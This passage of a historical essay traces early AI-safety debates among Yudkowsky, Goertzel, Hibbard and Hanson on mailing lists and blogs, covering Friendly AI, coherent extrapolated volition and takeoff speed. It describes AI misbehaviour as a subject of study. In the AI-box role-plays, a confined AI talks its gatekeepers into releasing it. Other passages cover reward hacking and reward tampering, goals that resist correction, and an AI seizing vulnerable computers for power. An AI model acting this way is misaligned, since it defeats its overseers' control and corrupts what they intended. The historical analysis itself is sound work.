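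Goertzel agreed that this could happen, but said that nothing Yudkowsky had written gave even a rough idea of how likely it was. Yudkowsky admitted this. His confidence rested on a theory he hadn't written down, which would take a book to explain, and he asked Goertzel to consider trusting him as one might trust a physicist. He also proposed a test using AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that is simple enough to reason about exactly. If Goertzel's way of raising an AI would lead to disaster when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel couldn't see why, he should admit that he wasn't ready to build anything smarter than a human. Goertzel replied that he had to leave for a meeting about funding and hadn't thought hard about AIXI.

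It was a bad answer to a good question, but Goertzel was entitled to want the argument in writing, and he was still asking for it in 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete", which includes most of his side of this debate. They argued without much ill feeling. The front matter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's long treatise on the subject, includes a blurb from Goertzel calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years.

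### Regulation

In May 2003 the question of speed came up again in an argument about government. Hibbard told the list there were three possible policies: prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; regulate it, as Hibbard himself wanted; or leave it unregulated, which he described as the position of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) and "most members" of the list. This is an opponent's impression, but he gave it to the members themselves, and it fits the libertarian leanings many of them had brought from the Extropians.

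Belief in a fast takeoff may also explain some of the opposition. Goertzel had said a few days earlier that regulation and peer review could help in a soft takeoff, but that a hard takeoff would leave no time for them. By then he expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he didn't find very reassuring.

Hibbard thought that years or decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because machines, like people, would need long experience to develop good judgement. He didn't want regulation yet, since nobody was close to building real intelligence. He answered the objection that officials were too stupid to understand the designs by saying that the Manhattan Project had employed some very clever officials, and that the designers would have to prove their systems safe. He also rejected the claim that regulation would let outlaws win, because outlaws would have to hide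 their computers and staff, while a government project could have an enormous budget. He found it harder to say what to do about countries that didn't regulate, and could only hope that the world would be more cooperative by then.

According to *SIAI critique*, Hibbard's own index to the debate, the institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. He also accused the institute's supporters of contempt for democracy. The list's members had identified a real policy question about twenty years before most governments did, but few of them were interested in working on it.

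### Decline

The list held its first live chat on 9 February 2002, on a server borrowed from the Extropy Institute. A couple of years later, SL4's page for the chat room said a dozen or more people would be there at any hour. It described the room as sometimes friendly to newcomers, but warned that the person helping them might be a stray visitor who "thinks the Singularity is a kind of fish". The page gave times in "Singularity Standard Time", meaning the time in Atlanta, where Yudkowsky lived.

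Worley remembers the chat as great fun and "a huge time suck", and says that the list began to die down after a couple of years, around when people moved to the chat. His dates are probably too early, because the arguments with Goertzel and Hibbard were still active in 2002 and 2003. He also remembers a growing feeling that the members were "all too stupid to help" with making AI safe. By his account, Yudkowsky once got so frustrated with his attempts at basic probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. Yudkowsky eventually stopped coming to the chat room, and it faded too.

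Other old members, looking back in 2011, blamed the format. One said the worst thing about SL4 was the repetition, since the same misunderstandings kept coming back and nobody had compiled a list of the best messages to point people to. Another was willing to subscribe but suspected that many potential readers wouldn't bother, and so started commenting on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky began writing in 2006. They also remembered good things, including Wei Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky and Rolf Nelson's proposal for deterring a hostile AI.

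In March 2011 a member suggested formally closing the list. The few people who replied didn't agree. Two months later the same member tried again, with figures showing that LessWrong, then two years old, was about a thousand times more active. Soon afterwards the member unsubscribed, reporting that only spam had arrived since. The discussion turned to who would look after the old messages once nobody was paying for the domain name. A copy of them is now on Wei Dai's website.

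## The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, 2000 to 2006

In March 1999, Yudkowsky launched a mailing list for "Singularitarians". He reserved it for people working to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible" and sent futuristic debate elsewhere. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur he had met through the Extropians list.

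Six days after the founding, Yudkowsky (2000), then twenty, asked other list members in *Research Fellowship rules?* what paperwork the institute needed to pay him as a research fellow, and whether he had to work out his own taxes. When a questioner that September suggested that the institute might be there to "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky replied, "We're here to build the superintelligence", in a message that Atkins quoted on the list.

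### The case for speed

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already argued that a superintelligence was needed urgently to protect humanity from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky posted the finished version to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, through war more than by accident, and that it might arrive within a few years. He believed a superintelligence could prevent this and that AI would be easier to develop than enhanced humans, so he set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, for writing a seed AI. He allowed that nanotechnology might come more slowly, but thought nobody could count on "delaying until 2020".

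Yudkowsky thought that writing a mind would be too expensive for any single project, so he planned to spread the work. Volunteers would build the core of the AI as open-source software. It would first serve as a programming tool that found bugs and cut the cost of software, and companies would then improve it for their own profit. A nonprofit institute would start with one or two developers, and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for more. He thought supporters should oppose or evade any government regulation of the work, by moving the project to Australia or China if necessary. If nanotechnology came first, the priority would be to get some people to safety in space stations.

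The argument for speed is reasonable if AI is safe by default and nanotechnological war is imminent. But the war was not imminent, and the plan barely considers that the AI might be the greater danger. That possibility means the risks of hurrying have to be weighed against the benefits, as den Otter had pointed out on the Extropians list in 1998.

Much of the plan was obsolete within months. By September 2000 Yudkowsky believed that a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had thought, so a small private team could write it without open-source volunteers or a new industry. The institute did start work on Flare, a programming language for AI, in July 2001, but cancelled it in 2003.

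### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky had believed that a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it, provided that anything was right at all. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructs an argument, which he dates to 1997, for setting aside the possibility that nothing was right. He reasoned that if nothing matters, every outcome has a value of zero and no choice is better than any other, so the possibility doesn't affect what to do. People should therefore act as if something matters, and build a superintelligence to find out what it is. If the machine then wiped out humanity, either that would be right or nothing would be, and neither case gives anyone a reason not to build it.

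This argument leaves out the most important case, in which human survival is worth something and the machine doesn't care about it. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind intelligent enough to recognize a moral truth would act on it. Bostrom had challenged that assumption in December 1998, but a much smaller objection was the first to shift Yudkowsky's view.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky recalls wondering in 2000 whether people might want an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless". He thought Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would probably prefer to live in any case. He felt he owed Atkins a fallback plan, so he began to work out how to build a morality into a machine, which he saw as a minor fix to a sound theory.

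Yudkowsky's earlier *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) narrows the date further. He wrote there that he had made his "huge philosophical blunder" at sixteen and did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He turned twenty-one on 11 September 2000. If Atkins began paying when the institute opened, the first doubt falls in the six weeks between late July and early September. According to its tax filings, the institute's original purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but a charity files its annual return after the year is over, so the word "Friendly" may date from after the founding.

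By April 2001, when the Singularity Institute announced its tax-exempt status in a notice carried by the Foresight Institute, it was "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI" to other projects. Yudkowsky later said that he still saw Friendly AI at the time as a contingency plan, in case morality turned out not to bind every mind. But he sounds more worried in his writing from 2001, where he says that the future of humanity is at stake.

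Yudkowsky dates his full change of mind to some time after April 2002, when he circulated a paper on how evolution had produced human intelligence. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how he was also writing a science fiction story about a device that used a physical effect to force certain outcomes. He saw that evolution, human intelligence and the device each squeezed the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does so an optimization process. An AI of this kind needs a model that predicts the results of its actions and a function that scores those results. Its makers could put in any scoring function, moral or immoral, and the same machinery would steer the world towards whatever scored highest. He concluded that his own earlier design would have killed everyone and turned all the matter it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers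 with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't sure of the order of events, or even the years. One reader who had been there replied that most of the change happened about a year earlier, and remembered an "intense relief" when the treatise on Friendly AI came out. Both accounts may be right, because Yudkowsky could have accepted in 2001 that a superintelligence might be dangerous and realized only later that his own design certainly was. By May 2003 he was telling people that they might destroy the world by accident, and in December 2004 he told SL4 that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He later put the new view more generally in a list of claims, writing that intelligence can serve "any compact goal" and that AIs are "not automatically nice". The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic, agreed with the second claim in his reply to the list.

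Yudkowsky still wanted to move quickly after the change. Originally he had hoped to build a superintelligence before somebody misused nanotechnology, and now he wanted to build a safe one before somebody else built one that was unsafe. The new reasoning is a better argument for careful design, but it still makes building quickly look like a safety measure.

### Creating Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined an AI as Friendly if its actions benefit humans and don't harm them, from the time it can make plans in the real world and however far it advances after that. This definition rules out any safeguard that depends on the AI being stupid or misinformed, since it will fail as the AI improves. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that people could not restrain the AI by force.

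In 2002, Yudkowsky tested a version of the assumption that a person who has decided to keep an AI confined will necessarily manage it. In two role-played conversations, he played a confined AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. Both volunteers, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, let the AI out. Two volunteers are a small sample, and nobody else can judge how Yudkowsky did it because the players kept their conversations private, but the results do undermine the assumption.

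Much of the treatise is about the mistake of imagining that an AI would have human motives. Humans are selfish and retaliate when attacked because evolution favoured ancestors who behaved that way. It also favoured people who sincerely overestimate their own merits, since a sincere believer is more convincing than a liar. A machine has no such ancestors, so it might still retaliate, but only after working out that this would help it achieve a goal it already had. Yudkowsky therefore dismissed the standard film plot in which robots come to resent their masters and rebel.

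On SL4, Goertzel had made a similar point about evolution and found it reassuring. Yudkowsky saw that it applies to good motives too, because a machine wouldn't inherit pity or common sense any more than spite. He gave the example of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone.

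The treatise then describes how a designer should arrange an AI's goals. The AI values its top goal, the supergoal, for its own sake. It values every other goal, called a subgoal, only because it predicts that the subgoal will serve the supergoal. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but each has come to treat its own side of the road as a moral cause. A Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side had fewer accidents, and would switch without regret if the evidence changed. He wanted the whole goal system to work like this, so that no subgoal could override the goal it was meant to serve.

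This makes everything depend on the supergoal, and the programmers may get it wrong. An AI that maximizes a fixed quantity will resist correction, as the paperclip maximizer would. Yudkowsky proposed making the AI uncertain about its own supergoal. It would treat its programmers' written goal as an estimate of Friendliness, just as a thermometer reading is an estimate of the temperature, and treat what they told it later as further evidence. Such an AI would have a reason to welcome correction, since it would be learning more about what it was trying to do.

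Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to examine how it came to have its goals. If a programmer meant to type "do not harm people" but left out the "not", an AI with a fixed goal would start harming people. An AI that looked into the cause of the instruction would find that the programmer had meant the opposite, and would discount the typing error. He wrote that, ideally, an AI should do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

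This was the treatise's most original idea, but an AI that looks for mistakes in its goals needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and somebody has to supply that standard correctly. Bill Hibbard, SL4's advocate of regulation, noticed this gap. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he complained that the institute's recommendations used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. The treatise's full definition of Friendliness required the AI to sort the contents of human minds into what everybody shares, what varies from person to person and what belongs to an individual personality. Hibbard objected that only a superintelligence could do that, and asked what would guide the AI until it became one.

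Yudkowsky replied the next day that the treatise was "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI through its senses and computations it knows how to perform. His own work did not meet this standard. By June 2006 he couldn't think offhand of a positive proposal in the treatise that he would still call correct, apart from a piece of standard probability theory, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other people's ideas.

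### Coherent extrapolated volition

In May 2004 the institute was still very small. It had appointed its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, only that March, and it was asking donors in its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to back a $10,000 matching fund for Yudkowsky's work. Around the same time, Yudkowsky finished an essay on what purpose a Friendly AI should serve, if anyone could build one.

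The essay begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of box A his "decision", and the choice he would have made if he had known the facts, box B, his "volition". He thought a powerful AI should act on people's volitions because he considered an AI that grants wishes literally too dangerous to use.

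The diamond is an easy case because Fred lacks only one fact. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a threat to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve was not part of Fred's volition, although this conclusion took more guesswork than the one about the diamond.

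He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out such a volition for all of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". It would then act only where the predicted wishes agreed, which is what "coherent" refers to. Agreement would depend on the strength of wishes as well as numbers, so a firm wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused wish held by 60 percent.

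Yudkowsky also thought it should be easier to forbid something than to require it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's far wiser future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake.

He meant this as an initial procedure, not a permanent government. The AI would use it to find out what procedure people would prefer, and would replace itself if they wanted something else. This is also why he rejected giving each person their own wish. A collective procedure could create a system of individual wishes if everyone together wanted one, but people under a system of individual wishes could never vote to change its basic rules, so any mistake the programmers made in writing those rules would be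 permanent.

Yudkowsky was frank about what could go wrong:

- People's extrapolated wishes might never agree, or might be too unpredictable to calculate. He wanted the AI to stop safely if that happened.
- Most people might turn out to be unkind even on reflection. If 80 percent of humanity didn't care about fairness, they might permit cruelty to newly created minds or exclude the other 20 percent from the process. He called this "a real possibility" and would not add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.
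- To predict people accurately, the AI might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulations were themselves people. He asked readers to raise the problem again in a year.
- A person might have to inspect the predicted future and approve or reject it before the AI acted. Yudkowsky called this person the Last Judge. But an observer from 1800 would find parts of the year 2000 horrifying, including some of the improvements, so the judge's horror would not prove that anything had gone wrong.

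The largest gap, which he admitted, was that the essay didn't cover how to build any of this. He divided Friendly AI into three problems. He thought keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory, choosing a good purpose was harder, and specifying a goal that doesn't kill everyone was hardest. For example, an AI whose goal was to have people press a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

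He also worried that readers would focus on the wrong part of the essay, the question of what humanity's volition would turn out to be. Anyone who wanted to argue about that on SL4 had to donate to the institute first, though people offering technical criticism did not. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass lasting until the singularity.

### Hibbard's political objection

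Hibbard's first complaint in 2003 had been that the institute ignored politics. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on computers costing five billion dollars, not on a researcher's desktop, so their owners would be corporations and governments. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. Researchers might well have better intentions, but their employers would own the results. He thought only a public movement that forced governments to regulate AI could make these owners serve everyone else.

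Yudkowsky answered that few people want to destroy the world on purpose. "The problem is people doing it by ..." he said. He argued that someone who doesn't know how to give an AI any particular values can't give it selfish ones either, so people fighting over its values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Someone who did know how could just as easily give it values that represented humanity. He thought Hibbard was picturing AIs as tools that improve gradually, at about the same rate for everybody, overseen by officials who could judge an AI's morality from its design. Yudkowsky expected that the first AI would improve itself suddenly, and he didn't think an official could recognize a safe design.

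Yudkowsky was right that Hibbard had skipped a step, since an owner's bad intentions matter only if the AI carries them out. But his own reply also assumes that anyone skilled enough to control an AI would be too wise to use it for something "small and mean", and he offered little support for this beyond saying that he found the alternative hard to believe. Many people in history have been excellent at something difficult and used it badly. Hibbard's forecast about who would own the largest AI systems has held up much better, and it doesn't depend on whether takeoff is fast or slow.

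In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that the institute could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense to a working AI. If it did, he thought, the government would take over the project. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist whom the government had threatened with prison after he applied in 1977 to patent an encryption device. Hibbard also asked what would stop somebody else from building a different AI if Yudkowsky's safely shut itself down because humanity's wishes failed to agree, a question Yudkowsky's essay did not answer.

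Hibbard also made a weaker objection, that Gödel's incompleteness theorem was an obstacle to the institute's plan to prove that an AI's goal would never change. The theorem shows that some true statements can't be proved within a given system, but it doesn't show that the stability of an AI's goal is one of them. A related difficulty does arise when an AI has to trust the proofs of its own successors.

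### The smiley faces

The most useful part of their argument concerned Hibbard's plan, which he had published in a computer graphics journal in 2001. He wanted to give intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans" instead of restraining them with laws. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more powerful machines as a fixed source of reward, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and take it into account.

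Yudkowsky attacked the plan in a draft chapter on AI risk for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. He asked whether such a machine, if it became powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard indignantly accused him of a "preference for drama over reason". Yudkowsky later quoted this reply in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard argued that any superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human being, and that it made no sense to imagine a machine clever enough to rule the world but unable to do something any person can do.

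In June 2006 Yudkowsky answered with a story, probably a legend, about a neural network that the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without tanks on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather. It failed because its examples could be sorted by either tanks or weather and it learned the rule its trainers didn't want, not because it was too stupid to find tanks.

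He then set out the problem more exactly, in a message that Hibbard reproduced in his reply. An AI learns from fifteen examples. Three are human smiles, marked as good, and the other twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Later, when it is far more powerful, it meets things that were not in its training, including galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. A rule that counts only human smiles as good fits all fifteen examples perfectly, but so does a rule that also counts smiley faces, and nothing in the new data shows which one the programmers had in mind. The AI can easily tell a smile from a smiley face, but it may still classify both as good. A network the size of a planet, trained on the same examples, could make the same mistake.

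People can't easily correct the error by watching the AI, either. While the AI is weak, it can't make billions of smiley faces, so nobody can mark them as bad. Once it can make them, the reward from all those faces far outweighs its programmers' frowns.

Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a kind of program that Hibbard had never proposed. By reinforcement learning he meant any process in which rewards shape behaviour, and he thought that both evolution and the human brain worked that way. He argued that humans agree almost unanimously that a smiley face isn't a person, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI rewarded for agreeing with humans would learn to classify things as they do. He had also given up the idea of a fixed detector. In a 2004 paper he had proposed two processes that would both keep learning. One would learn to recognize human happiness and be rewarded when people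 agreed with it, and the other would learn how to behave and be rewarded for the happiness that the first one recognized.

Yudkowsky didn't think the extra layer helped. An AI rewarded for agreement could fill the galaxy with microscopic loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

In this exchange Hibbard repeatedly inferred what an AI would want from what it would know. A superintelligence would certainly know what people mean by happiness, but that helps only if its reward depends on that meaning and not on some signal that usually accompanies it. Hibbard's condition was that the AI's reward should be agreement with humans, but he needed to show how to achieve that. His argument was stronger when he said that Yudkowsky had not proved that every form of reinforcement learning must fail. Yudkowsky had described a way for it to fail but had no estimate of how likely that was, which was also Goertzel's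 complaint about him in 2003. Hibbard said that nobody could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was about the best anyone could offer.

### Later problems and trained models

Several problems in these texts became standard topics in alignment research under other names. Researchers now say "specification gaming" or "reward hacking" when a system scores well on a measure but fails to do what the measure was meant to track, as the smiley-face machine does. The AI that takes over its own reward button is an example of "reward tampering". The fifteen examples illustrate "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions. Yudkowsky's search for an AI that would let people correct its goals became the problem of "corrigibility".

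Hibbard's 2004 design resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later method that is now common in training chatbots. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. The method is useful, but it has the weakness that Yudkowsky described, since a model trained too hard on the predictions can find answers that score highly but that people don't like.

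Yudkowsky's designs have dated more than his criticisms. He expected programmers to write an AI's goal system, with an explicit supergoal and subgoals that followed from it. Developers of modern language models instead train a large network on examples and feedback, so they can't write down a supergoal in code or mark it as uncertain. These models also learn much about human concepts from text before any training on rewards. They can distinguish a smiley face from a happy person, much as Hibbard expected, so it is harder to get them to act on what people mean than to get them to understand it.

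Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard ran an experiment. Yudkowsky's fifteen examples were labels in an email, and Hibbard's reinforcement learner was an algorithm that he said nobody had yet discovered. Researchers with a trained model can change its training examples, test it in new conditions and count how often it goes wrong. In 2006 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he needed to move on to other work, and offered to settle the matter with a footnote linking to both sides.

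## Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, 2006 to 2012

Yudkowsky spent most of the three years after his argument with Hibbard writing about how people reason. He still wanted to build a safe AI, but he had tried for years to get other people involved and mostly failed. He decided that the advanced arguments were no use to readers who lacked the basics, so he would have to explain the basics first.

Yudkowsky had in mind general errors in human reasoning. For example, people respond only weakly to the size of a problem. In an experiment by William Desvousges and colleagues, one group offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, and another offered $88 to save 200,000. Someone who thinks like this may find human extinction only a little worse than a large accident. Yudkowsky joked that unless the audience understood such errors, AI research could never compete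 for support with a society for treating rare diseases in cute kittens. Another mistake was to ask what "AIs" would do, as if they would all behave alike, when two possible AIs could differ far more than any two humans.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted to recruit better reasoners before he recruited AI researchers. This plan was dangerous because anyone who blames disagreement on other people's faulty reasoning has an excuse not to listen to them. Robin Hanson was a good check on this danger, because he knew the research on bias very well and still thought Yudkowsky was wrong about AI.

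### Overcoming Bias and the Sequences

The two men began writing together on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with backing from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Yudkowsky later published an essay there almost every day for long stretches. Commenters included Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind. According to a December 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), the blog received more than 250,000 page views a month.

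Readers call these essays the Sequences because Yudkowsky arranged them in series and linked each to the earlier ones it relied on. They cover probability, evolution, quantum physics and ethics. Many prepare the reader to think about AI without mentioning it. The essays on natural selection, for instance, describe a process that produces wings and eyes without wanting anything, which makes it easier to imagine a powerful AI without human feelings.

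This arrangement dealt with the repetition that had worn people out on SL4. But a critic might now have to read hundreds of essays before responding. When Hanson wanted to discuss the intelligence explosion in June 2008, Yudkowsky complained that his answer was "coming way out of order in the posting sequence".

### Hanson's case from economic growth

From June to December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed on the blog their old Extropians argument about the speed of AI progress. The institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a comic-book sound effect, used here to mean an AI's sudden leap in ability.

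Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost without precedent, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single AI, written by hand, would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

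Hanson based his case on economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article from the same year, he divided the human past into three eras of roughly steady growth:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Number of doublings | Growth compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times as fast |
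| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60 times as fast |

If another change of era again made growth 60 to 250 times as fast, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is faster than these figures imply. He thought the change might already be overdue, since the industrial era had lasted for more doublings than either earlier era.

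Two transitions are a very small sample. Hanson suggested adding earlier ones, such as the start of brain growth in animals, but called the evidence for these very speculative. He also told Yudkowsky there was a 25 to 50 percent chance that the pattern wouldn't continue.

Hanson argued that an improvement in one industry couldn't speed up a whole economy this much. Manufacturing made up less than a tenth of the American economy, so even a revolution in nanotechnology would have a limited effect. But about two thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human workers would change almost everything. He expected this machine to be a copy of a human brain, scanned in detail and run on a computer. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. Employers could then make workers as fast as they could make computers. Growth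 would be explosive even if no machine was cleverer than a person, so his prediction didn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

He also expected the gains to spread among many parties. In *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), he argued that the pioneers of each new era had gained a smaller advantage than those of the era before. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe. One reason was that ideas had become easier to copy, so latecomers could adopt an innovation before its inventors displaced them. Another was that regions had come to depend on one another. He added that the economy now doubled in fewer human generations, which left less time for one group to outgrow the rest. He admitted that this last reason depended on the length of a generation. It looks weak for software, which can copy itself in minutes. A commenter also questioned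 whether rivals could copy AI so easily, because they could study a farm or a factory, but a company could keep its AI's code on its own server.

Hanson's favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson thought that if any small group was going to improve itself until it far outpaced the rest of the world, it should have been this one. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky replied that the team's output didn't feed back strongly enough into its own abilities, since better tools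 didn't improve the engineers' brains.

### Yudkowsky's case for one runaway system

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson was extending trends past the point where their causes would change. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had held while the work was done by human engineers, whose neurons always ran at the same speed. Yudkowsky would be "downright indignant" if minds a million times faster took over and progress didn't speed up.

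He returned to the distinction he had drawn for Goertzel in 2002, between a designer that stays the same and one whose improvements change the designer itself, and extended it to evolution. Natural selection designed animals for hundreds of millions of years, but the animals hardly ever changed how natural selection worked (sex was a rare exception). An AI that could rewrite all of its own thinking would break this pattern.

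*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) puts the contrast into equations. Let *y* be ability, *t* time and *m* a constant. If an unchanging designer adds improvements at a steady rate, then *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If that ability is itself used to make improvements, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives exponential growth, like compound interest. Yudkowsky didn't expect a real AI to follow either curve exactly. He thought its improvements would either produce too few further improvements, so that progress died away, or produce so many that its ability shot upwards. A rise slow enough for people to follow would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns".

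The equations don't show that the range between a halt and an explosion is so narrow. If returns diminish so that d*y*/d*t* = *m*√*y*, ability grows roughly as the square of time, which falls within that range. If d*y*/d*t* = *my*², ability becomes infinite after a finite time. Nobody in 2008 knew which equation was closest to the truth. Even with exponential growth, *m* determines whether ability doubles every hour or every decade, and a commenter asked why Yudkowsky didn't estimate it. Yudkowsky had already written that the real course would be too irregular for such an estimate, and that he would stick to the qualitative prediction "AI go FOOM".

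Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting sudden jumps are more persuasive, because they don't depend on the equations. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and each one runs on far more hardware, so it contributes more to the next. Yudkowsky compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself.

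He also noted that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. This example from human evolution suggested to him, though only "lightly", that general intelligence has a threshold beyond which a mind becomes much more powerful. He expected the biggest jump to come when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

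Speed also explains why a single system might win. A project one month ahead of its nearest rival would be about 6 percent more able if ability doubled every year, but about twenty times as able if it doubled every week, with the gap still widening. An AI that could make its own improvements would also have less need to trade with anyone or share what it had learned.

### What they left unsettled

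Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on which evidence should count. Hanson distrusted forecasts built from imagined details, and complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which nobody had tested on other events. Yudkowsky thought past trends were a poor guide to something new. He also admitted he was surprised when Hanson suggested checking his theory against historical growth rates, because he had never thought of doing so.

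Hanson derived a test from Yudkowsky's claim that changes to the designer matter most. If the claim was right, writing and science, which changed how people think, should have produced some of the largest jumps in growth. Science fits fairly well, since it came shortly before industry, but Hanson's figures show no jump when writing appeared, whereas farming made growth about 250 times as fast.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, which a small team might get right through a few deep insights. Hanson thought it also required a great many small pieces of knowledge. If he was right, a single team couldn't easily pull far ahead of everyone else, because it would need thousands of other people's discoveries.

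By December, Yudkowsky said his core argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Hanson added that many people would see any attempt to build a world-ruling AI as an act of war, however kind its intended values. Yudkowsky found this unfair, since he planned for the AI to act on humanity's wishes, not his own.

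Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Hanson opposed it. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he counted the result as a "win", though he thought he deserved little credit because contrarians usually win such debates.

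Large neural networks, rather than handwritten code or copied brains, turned out to be the method that worked. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* had come closer to describing them, guessing that the code would be short and already well optimized, and that the mind would be a huge collection of learned connections, which would be hard for the AI to understand or improve. Hanson's expectation that abilities would spread has held up so far, since several companies have built leading models within months of one another. Yudkowsky was right that learning would matter more than entering facts by hand, which was the approach of Cyc, a project Hanson admired.

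Later researchers restated the dispute as one between "slow" and "fast" takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022), a slow takeoff would let people test systems slightly below the human level and bring in governments, but no single group would control the outcome. As of late 2026, informed people still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming, and those who expect one give dates from a few years to several decades away. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so the feedback Good described has begun in a weak form, but nobody has shown how far it will go.

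### LessWrong

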